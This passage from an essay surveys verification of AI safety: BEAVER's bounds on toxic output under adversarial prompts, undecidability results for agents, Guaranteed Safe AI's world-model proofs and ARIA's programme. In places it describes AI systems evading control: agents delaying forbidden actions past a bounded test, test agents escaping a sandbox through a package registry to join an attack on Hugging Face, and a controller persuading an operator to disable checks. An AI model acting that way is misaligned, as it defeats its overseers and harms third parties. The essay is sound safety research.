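| Qwen3 4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3 30B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt and left 40% to 54% of the code prompts unresolved. It identified 7.6 times as many prompts with a risk of toxicity as a sampling-based method did, while using less than a quarter of the forward passes.

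That rival method is weaker than ordinary sampling because its results must also be certain. It draws responses at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones, so a repeated response adds no information. If a small chance of error is acceptable, it is enough to count violations in a random sample. At 32 tokens per response, the budget of 2,500 forward passes allows about 78 responses. On average, at least 68% of Gemma's probability went to toxic responses, so a typical sample would contain about 53 toxic ones, compared with about 8 for a prompt at the 10% limit. Counting would have identified most of these risky prompts as well.

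BEAVER's certainty is more useful when violations are rare, but the bounds in its experiments were too far apart to prove that they are. On the toxicity prompts, the average gap between the bounds was 21 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. Proving that violations occur in fewer than one in a thousand responses would require a gap below 0.1 points. By the 3/N rule, about 3,000 sampled responses without a violation would establish the same limit with 95% confidence.

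*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) focuses on rare violations. Its algorithm uses the model's internal activations to predict which continuations are most likely to turn harmful, and explores those first. The harmful responses it finds give a proven lower limit on the probability of harm, even when that probability is extremely small. A lower limit can only show that a model is unsafe. When Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own implementation of the method with BEAVER's budget, it identified fewer risky prompts than BEAVER did.

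BEAVER can also test whether a reasoning model's answer matches the thinking it writes out first. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task and bounded the probabilities of the answers that could follow each chain. Of the chains that contained a draft of code without insecure patterns, 22% in one model and 49% in another were still followed by a risky answer. Anyone who judged safety by reading the reasoning would have missed these cases.

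A BEAVER bound holds for one set of weights, one prompt, one way of picking tokens and one maximum length. Rewording the prompt requires a new run, and longer responses are harder to bound because the number of possible continuations grows with every token. The bound also depends on the oracle. If Detoxify misses an insult, BEAVER counts it as acceptable, and this does not invalidate the proof.

### Certificates for a collection of prompts

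To make claims about more than one prompt, researchers draw prompts at random from a stated distribution and calculate a confidence interval. Wadhwa and colleagues did this with their 300 prompts. BEAVER found that 54 of the toxicity prompts (18%) were risky for Qwen3 4B, so, with 95% confidence, at least 14% of prompts in the distribution are risky for that model. This lower bound was between 83% and 90% for Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Llama. For the email addresses, it was at least 42% for every model.

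The distribution in these experiments contains only 3,200 to 10,000 prompts, made by pairing each of 32 or 50 requests with 100 to 200 sets of adversarial instructions. The certificate doesn't cover attacks the team didn't think of. *Lumos* (2025) describes a related certificate that averages BEAVER's bounds over 50 random prompts instead of counting the risky prompts.

A certificate can fail badly when the prompts change. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studies models that state how confident they are and answer only when their confidence is above a threshold. The experimenters chose thresholds for five models to keep the error rate below 20% on a set of science questions. When they applied the same thresholds to questions about common misconceptions, all five exceeded that limit, and one had an error rate of almost 50%.

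Some certificates cover every small change to a prompt. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts randomised smoothing to text to guarantee that a system still detects a harmful request after an attacker changes a few tokens or adds some at the end. It reports that certifying 50 requests, with a million samples each, took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence, so the guaranteed confidence that all 50 are correct is 50%.

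### Replacing the transformer with an automaton

More ambitiously, Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the language model with a weighted automaton, a simpler system that verifiers can handle for all prompts at once. Such an automaton has finitely many states and a weight for each move between states on a given token. To calculate its output for a text, we multiply the weights along each possible path through the states and add up the results. The hidden Markov models from the work on belief states are a special case. Existing algorithms can check properties of weighted automata and decide whether two are equivalent.

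Agarwal and colleagues describe a conversion in two steps, for a transformer with a single attention layer.

1. Attention calculates a weighted average. A recurrent network can calculate the same average by reading the tokens in order and keeping running totals.
2. To turn the recurrent network into an automaton, make a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the network's output for that beginning followed by that ending. If every row is a combination of d basic rows, an automaton with d states can reproduce the table.

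For instance, if a source picks each letter independently, all the rows are multiples of one another and one state is enough. When the rows are only approximately combinations of d basic ones, the automaton is approximate too, and Agarwal and colleagues bound its error. This bound serves the same purpose as the error series for the pendulum.

The table's size is the main obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, it has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the table grows exponentially and have not yet tried the method on a real transformer. Their first step is also limited because the running totals depend on the latest token, and the recurrent network has to start again for each new one.

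The second part of their paper tests whether a model's outputs follow the same distribution as a given automaton, using only samples from the model. The test is supposed to accept every model whose distance from the automaton is below a threshold and reject every model above it. No fixed number of samples can achieve this for distances very close to the threshold, so the claim needs a margin between the two cases. The test would also need around 10⁴⁵ samples for texts of up to ten tokens.

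### Rice's theorem

Several papers from 2026 argue that the difficulty is more fundamental, because the theory of computation rules out a general method for verifying AI agents. Most of them build on Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem, which concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

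*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses an example to show why no gatekeeper can always decide correctly whether a program is safe. In the example, a program is safe if it never performs one forbidden operation, "opening the safe". For any gatekeeper, someone could write a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code. If the answer is "safe", the program opens the safe, and if the answer is "unsafe", it does nothing, so the gatekeeper is wrong in both cases.

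A program can be hard to verify even if it doesn't refer to itself. Pérez-Acle describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any feasible test, but no one can certify that it will never open the safe without proving the conjecture.

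*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies this reasoning to language models that can write and run code. One example is an agent that runs a program, waits for it to finish and then runs a dangerous one. The agent is unsafe if and only if the first program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. The paper also shows that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, one agent might write code but never run it, while another runs whatever code it finds.

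### What the theorems assume

These proofs require programs with no limit on running time or memory. A language model with a fixed limit on its input and output doesn't meet this condition. One could in principle run it on every prompt and add up the probabilities of the responses that violate a constraint, so the question is decidable. Franco and Gershenson agree that the model itself is finite and say the problem lies in the tools it uses.

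Real computers are finite too, and most systems limit how long an agent's code may run. If the limit is T steps, a gatekeeper can decide whether a program opens the safe by running it in isolation for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right can't be much faster than this, because any gatekeeper that answers well before the limit is wrong about a program that consults it and then does the opposite of what it predicts. Without a time limit, a program with 300 bits of memory (less than 40 bytes) can pass through up to 2³⁰⁰ states before repeating one.

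Franco and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion for agents with limited context and running time. They find that deciding whether such an agent is safe is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. Such problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete problem that Reluplex solves. As with Reluplex, this is a worst-case result and doesn't show how hard typical cases are.

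The theorems also assume a checker that gives the right answer for every program. Engineers rarely need one, because they can refuse to run any program they can't verify. Linux does this with small programs that extend its kernel. Its eBPF verifier accepts only those it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle proves that every sound checker has to reject some safe programs, including one only slightly longer than the checker.

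Undecidability doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain how a short proof can cover infinitely many runs. The proof establishes a condition that holds when the program starts, that no step can break, and that rules out the forbidden event. The developers of seL4 proved their kernel correct despite Rice's theorem because they designed it so that a proof was possible.

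Rejecting programs does little harm if the useful ones are easy to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test that ran them for 8 steps missed 30%, but running them for 128 steps exposed every unsafe program in the collection. Because the programs were random, we can't infer from them how often an AI agent would write programs that are hard to check. An agent trying to evade such a test could delay the forbidden operation beyond any fixed number of steps.

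Another option is to run the program and block forbidden operations as they happen. Kang and Kim describe how this failed in July 2026, when OpenAI tested agents in an isolated environment that it had checked beforehand. The agents got out through the software package registry, which had some internet access. About 700 of them then helped attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Monitoring removes the need to predict what a program will do, but someone still has to show that every route out of the environment passes through the monitor.

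### Systems that change themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the strongest claim, arguing that no system can be both generally intelligent and permanently certifiable as safe. Melo and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that building AI systems that are finite and always stop would avoid Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita replies that, by a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, no algorithm can confirm every statement that is true in all finite structures. He accepts that a single finite system is decidable, but says that a system that rewrites itself could turn into any other finite system, so the guarantee has to cover all of them.

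This reply requires more than most users need. A program that rewrites itself on a fixed computer can only enter that computer's states, so someone who knows the hardware needs to consider only that one finite structure. The argument is stronger if the system can acquire new hardware or copy itself elsewhere.

His theorem about self-modification, which has the same form as Rice's, shows that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the next change. He concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have a lasting certificate, but this doesn't follow. If a computer has no connection to a safe, a program on it can rewrite itself for ever without opening the safe, and this can be proved without knowing what the program becomes. A designer could also allow only changes that come with a proof that the property still holds, though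 such a system would miss some improvements that are safe but hard to prove safe.

### Undecidable, intractable or unspecified

Suppose a language model agent can run any code it writes, with no limit on time or memory. No checker can determine for every such agent whether it will ever delete a certain file, because this question is undecidable. Designers can avoid the problem by limiting what the agent may run or by accepting only code that comes with a proof that it won't delete the file.

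If the model has no tools, an algorithm could determine whether any ten-token prompt gives it more than a 10% chance of revealing an address from a list, but checking all 10⁴⁷ prompts one by one is intractable. A method that used the structure of the weights might still succeed, and no theorem about undecidability rules it out. Mechanistic estimates might also help if they ever work on trained networks of this size, although they wouldn't be proofs.

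An algorithm cannot yet decide whether a language model ever gives harmful advice, because the question is not formally defined. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that every evaluation has to replace it with something a program can check. The impossibility theorems also need a formal substitute for harmfulness. Franco and Gershenson simply assume that some programs are dangerous, because Alice may consider a program safe if it harms Bob but not her. Faster computers or better proof techniques would not resolve such disagreements about what counts as dangerous.

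## Proving safety relative to a model of the world

Whether a language model's answer does harm depends on what people do with it, so a definition of harm has to cover more than the text. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose proofs that take into account the consequences of an AI system's outputs. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification, or at least that the probability of it failing to do so is below some bound.

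The paper's 17 authors include Christian Szegedy, whose 2013 paper made local robustness the standard property for image classifiers, and Clark Barrett, who co-developed Reluplex. They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

### Checking the output instead of the network

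Robustness certificates and the bounds on language models' responses concern only what a network outputs for a given input. A verifier with a world model can also assess outcomes, such as whether a plan would injure someone. It can often do this without examining the network, by checking the plan, design or program an AI system proposes before anyone acts on it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the guarantee then holds even if nobody understands the system that made the proposal.

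The approach therefore avoids the main difficulty of the earlier cases, finding a simple description that is true of a trained network, but it needs one that is true of the network's environment.

### A water tank with a proof

Suppose a neural network controls the pump that fills a town's water tank, and its job is to pump when electricity is cheap. The tank is 10 metres tall. A guarantee for it could have these parts:

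- World model: each minute, the network chooses a rate u between 0 and 0.5 metres per minute at which the pump raises the water level. The town's demand lowers the level at a rate that nobody controls but that always stays between 0 and 0.3 metres per minute. The sensor's reading, r, is within 0.1 metres of the true level.
- Specification: the level always stays between 1 and 10 metres.
- Verifier: before the pump obeys the network, a small program checks two worst cases. If the town uses no water, the level could reach r + 0.1 + u, which must not exceed 10. If the town uses as much as it can, the level could fall to r − 0.1 + u − 0.3, which must be at least 1.

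If a request fails either check, a simple backup controller takes over for that minute. It turns the pump off if the reading is above 5 metres, and otherwise pumps at 0.3 metres per minute. At a reading of 9.6 metres, for instance, the network may pump at 0.3 metres per minute but not 0.4, because the true level might already be 9.7 metres and could reach 10.1.

The proof shows that if the level is in range at the start of a minute, it stays in range until the next minute starts. A request that passes both checks is safe even in the worst case. The backup controller is also safe. With the pump off, the level can't rise, and it can't fall below 4.6 metres. With the pump at 0.3, the inflow covers the highest possible demand, so the level can't fall, and it can't rise above 5.4 metres.

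This argument never mentions the network's weights, so it holds for every network, including one that tries to flood the town. It does depend on several assumptions:

- The level is between 1 and 10 metres when the system starts.
- Demand never leaves its range. A burst pipe could push it above 0.3.
- The pump delivers the rate it is told to deliver. A valve could stick open.
- The sensor is never wrong by more than 0.1 metres.
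- The checking program and the backup controller work correctly and on time.
- The network can affect the tank only through its requests to the pump. This would be false if it could also recalibrate the sensor, or persuade an operator to switch off the checks.
- The town needs nothing from the tank except a level between 1 and 10 metres. The specification allows the water to be contaminated.

Engineers can investigate most of these assumptions with ordinary methods, which is much easier than working out what the network computes. The assumption about the network's influence is the exception, because it becomes harder to justify as the AI system becomes more capable.

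A monitor can detect some false assumptions while the system runs. Suppose the sensor freezes at 5 metres while the network pumps at 0.5. Even at the highest demand, the level must rise by at least 0.4 metres in two minutes, so the unchanged reading shows that something is wrong. But if the network pumps at only 0.2, the town could be using water at the same rate, so the frozen reading looks normal. If the town is actually using no water, the tank overflows after 25 minutes.

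### How sure the guarantee can be

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of a faulty world model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε in each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A year has 525,600 minutes. If the tank's model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any given minute, the formula guarantees only a 59% chance of a safe year. If the chance is one in a billion, the formula guarantees 99.95%. These figures are pessimistic, since a faulty model doesn't always lead to an overflow. For example, a brief surge in demand is harmless when the tank is half full.

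ε has to come from evidence about pumps, pipes and sensors, not from the proof. By the 3/N rule, it takes three billion minutes without a failure, or about 5,700 years of observation, to show with 95% confidence that a model fails in at most one minute in a billion. Engineers can shorten this by pooling records from many tanks. They can also use redundant parts, such as a second sensor, though this helps less if one event, like a lightning strike, can disable both.

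### Levels of rigour

The proposal covers a wide range of methods, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | a learned simulator that nobody can interpret | the intuitions of human judges | improvised tests |
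| 2 | learned causal models, compared with known scientific ones | ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | a standard set of tests |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written rules for limited properties | tests generated at random from templates |
| 4 | models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | formal logic, with networks that recognise human concepts | an automated search for failures, based on outputs |
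| 5 | none, because the property holds in every possible world | parts written by AI and audited by people | the same search, also using internal states |
| 6 | – | hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | a search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | everything people might want, in every context | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | level 7, with a known limit on what the search has missed |
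| 9 | – | – | a sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They consider a verifier strong enough only at level 8 or above. The tank's proof reaches level 10, with a world model and a specification at about level 3. BEAVER's toxicity bounds for language models are at level 9, but they involve no world model, and their specification is a trained classifier.

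A high level for one part doesn't make up for a low level in another. A level 10 proof that relies on a level 1 simulator establishes only what happens in the simulator.

People can write models by hand for tanks and some aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that they could write one for an economy or an ecosystem. They suggest having AI systems write the models as readable programs, or learning a range of models from data and weighting each by how well it fits. People are especially hard to model, since an accurate simulation of human behaviour would be a very advanced AI system. For this case, they propose listing everything a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold in every case. The tank's model treats the town's demand the same way.

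This caution can leave the verifier with nothing safe to approve. If demand could reach 1 metre per minute, twice the pump's maximum, no controller could keep the tank from running low. A model that allows for everything people might do could likewise rule out every useful action. In a discussion of the paper, one proponent agreed that the approach's most likely failure is a system that does nothing.

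### The claim that only proof will do

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the paper's authors, had made a stronger claim in 2023. In *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*, they argued that only mathematical proof can guarantee control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. They reasoned that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

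Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to extend down to the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips. On some memory chips, for example, reading one row very often can change the values stored in neighbouring rows, even though no instruction writes to them. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with sensors, memory and processors that come with proofs based on physics, and combine these into larger systems whose proofs rely on the proofs of their parts.

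They would also replace neural networks with ordinary programs where possible. One way is to use automated interpretability tools to extract the algorithm a network has learned and rewrite it as code that a verifier can check. This is less demanding than explaining the network, because the guarantee holds even if the extracted program differs from the network. The proof is about the program, which is what people run. But it is hard to find such a program for anything as complicated as a language model. Even for a network of 432 parameters, ARC has identified the function of only some of the neurons.

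A proof shows that something can't happen in the model, but a very capable system could search for places where the model is wrong, as the people who attacked the memory chips did. So Tegmark and Omohundro's argument from impossibility depends on the model having no errors that the system could exploit.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Critics doubt that such models are possible in the near future. They object that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to prove things. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the code would run as designed, not that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

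Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. They also note that current physics is extremely accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate. Their definition allows limits on the probability of harm as well as absolute proofs, so it doesn't require complete rules. But critics consider a probability much less valuable than a proof. An estimate that a machine will make a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is not reassuring, and the tank example shows how much evidence it takes to establish a very small probability.

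Proponents hope for DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make dangerous pathogens. Critics answer that the biology is too complex, because predicting whether a new virus would harm people means simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, which are far more complicated.

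The best reply is to prove something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. A machine that checks every order against a list of forbidden sequences needs no model of the body. This guarantee would be real and useful, but it wouldn't cover a pathogen that isn't on the list. The paper's other examples include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

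There may be no narrower task that can replace conversation. To prove that a chatbot never misinforms anyone, a verifier would need a model of the chatbot's readers and of everyone they pass its answers on to. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a robust definition of harmful advice would require a very detailed world model. One proponent suggests that, for now, highly capable systems should do tasks such as installing solar panels and follow a fixed script in any conversation. A sceptic replied that such a system could still influence people indirectly, for example through the designs it submits. The suggestion also leaves out chatbots, one of the main uses of language models.

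Even a perfect model needs data about the current state of the world. Google researchers who mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so critics don't expect detailed data on whole people soon. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone is not enough, since whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells. They would infer these facts from observations and allow for a wide margin of error. This works for the tank, where the only starting condition is the water level and an error of 0.1 metres does little damage. It works badly when small differences in the starting conditions lead to very different outcomes, because the range of possible outcomes soon includes disaster.

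Critics also ask how a buyer would know that a proof applies to their machine. The machine could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden circuit, and a person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that reveals tampering, including sensors that erase their secret keys when someone opens them. An erased key would show that the device no longer matches the one in the proof. But somebody still has to inspect the device when it is made, so critics are probably right that such proofs need continued physical inspection and, unlike proofs in mathematics, can't be checked by just anyone.

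Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This persuades me that the assumptions should be written down, but not that they will be accurate. They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would be impossible unless good models of the world existed. Richens and colleagues' theorem gives this some support, because it shows that an agent competent at long tasks must have learned how its environment works. However, people might be unable to read what the agent has learned. It might also cover only what matters for the agent's goals and leave out side effects that a safety proof has to include.

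### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a British one. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, set aside £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. It originally had three parts:

- Scaffolding would create languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs, and software to store and check them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list names 22 theory projects, whose joint output is supposed to be a single definition of these languages, about as long as a dissertation. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) gives a budget of £14.2 million for the software and its user interfaces.
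- Machine learning would receive £18 million to train AI systems to use these tools.
- Applications would test the approach on physical systems, such as power grids. According to University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams took part.

The intended result was a "gatekeeper", which would let a powerful AI system act only when a proof showed that the action was safe enough. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only with such gatekeepers.

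The programme changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each new leading model had been more capable than he expected. He thought that ordinary models would soon acquire most of the skills he had planned to fund, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant.

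ARIA then dropped the second phase of the applications on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, though the nine existing teams could finish their projects. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the original plan had assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, which turned out to be wrong. A gatekeeper is of little use if people can get an equally powerful system without one.

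Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, took over as director. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judged it less likely that countries would agree on gatekeepers in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by having AI systems produce verified software quickly and in large amounts. It moved the £18 million for machine learning to the tools.

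The physical applications have produced some results, but none is close to a certified AI system running a plant. One team studied medicine supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, and built mathematical models of the processes. Another works on power grids. University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* says that a promising method for coordinating many small devices is kept out of industrial use because it lacks safety guarantees. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists, among the project's outputs, a new learning method for such devices that accounts for the grid's limits and uncertainty. ARIA gave up its main planned test of whether guarantees relative to a world model work outside software when it dropped the second phase. Ammann still hopes to return to physical systems as the tools improve.

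### Why software is easier

A world model for software can be much simpler than one for a power grid or a human body. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, covers only attacks that work by sending data to a computer. These attacks can do only what the code and hardware allow, which researchers can in principle describe completely. The call excludes deceiving employees, tampering with suppliers' software, exploiting misconfigured systems, and using physical leaks such as a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that the attacks the call covers cause 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

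There is evidence that the approach works on this narrower problem. HACMS, an American military research programme, used verified components, including seL4, in real vehicles. The components withstood sustained attacks by hired experts, even in a helicopter that can carry a crew.

ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can make such proofs practical for widely used software and hardware. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals describes eight-week cycles in which a team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, independent attackers try to break it for one week, and the team spends the last week studying the results and choosing its next target.

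### Cheaper proofs

Proofs used to take so much work that people formally verified only a few small, important programs. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who worked on formal verification for twelve years before moving largely to testing, describes how the work adds up. The compiler CompCert has more than five lines of proof for every line of code. One study found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement, so a statement twice as long needs a proof about four times as long. Changing a verified program takes more work still. When the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year.

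AI systems are good at finding proofs, and a small conventional program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the AI system. This avoids the problem in the neural-network verification competition, where the organisers could catch a false proof only if another tool found a counterexample. A mistake in a checkable proof wastes time but can't get a false statement accepted, unless the checker has a bug.

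ARIA's call cites a benchmark with 12,504 specifications, for which language models had to write a program and a proof that it was correct. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically. They succeeded on 44% in Verus, a similar system for the programming language Rust, and on 27% in Lean, where proofs usually need more detail.

The benchmark appeared in 2025, and Donaldson reports a big improvement with the models released late that year. He had never used Lean, but with an AI model's help he quickly completed a sizeable proof in it. This is one expert's experience, and he was proving a mathematical result rather than verifying a large program. He hopes to find out how far this extends in Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to build verified software for running language models.

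### Specifications remain hard

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI predicted that AI would help with proofs but not much with world models and specifications, and the evidence so far fits this. The benchmark supplied the specifications, so the success rates don't measure how well anyone can write them.

A specification can look right and still omit a requirement. Suppose a programmer asks an AI system for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always outputs an empty list meets this specification, and the AI system could prove that it does. The programmer also has to specify that the output contains the same numbers as the input. This omission is easy to notice because everyone knows what sorting means. Nobody has a similarly complete list of requirements for a secure network connection, and harmless advice is even harder to specify.

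Donaldson disagrees with an older view that any engineer can learn to write specifications with simple mathematics, having found it harder than that. ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete and that the assumed threats may leave out real ones, which is one reason it hires attackers to test verified systems. Some hardware lacks a starting point for a formal specification, because manufacturers usually describe a processor's instructions in hundreds of pages of prose, with ambiguities that people notice only when two chips behave differently.

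Mistakes in specifications also matter more when proofs take little effort. A person who spends years on a proof has many chances to notice that the statement is wrong, but an AI system may prove it in an afternoon without anyone reading it closely. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a specification that works in normal situations may fail when a powerful system searches for the easiest way to satisfy it. Ammann expects people's trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and part of her programme develops ways for people to review them, such as showing reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions.

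Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems can also help with specifications by proposing them, criticising them, and finding situations in which two candidates lead to different verdicts. But no program can check whether a specification matches what people meant, so relying on an AI system for this does require trusting it. Ammann considers it an open question how much AI models can help the programme, since this depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. She also asks whether it is safe to assume that the leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.
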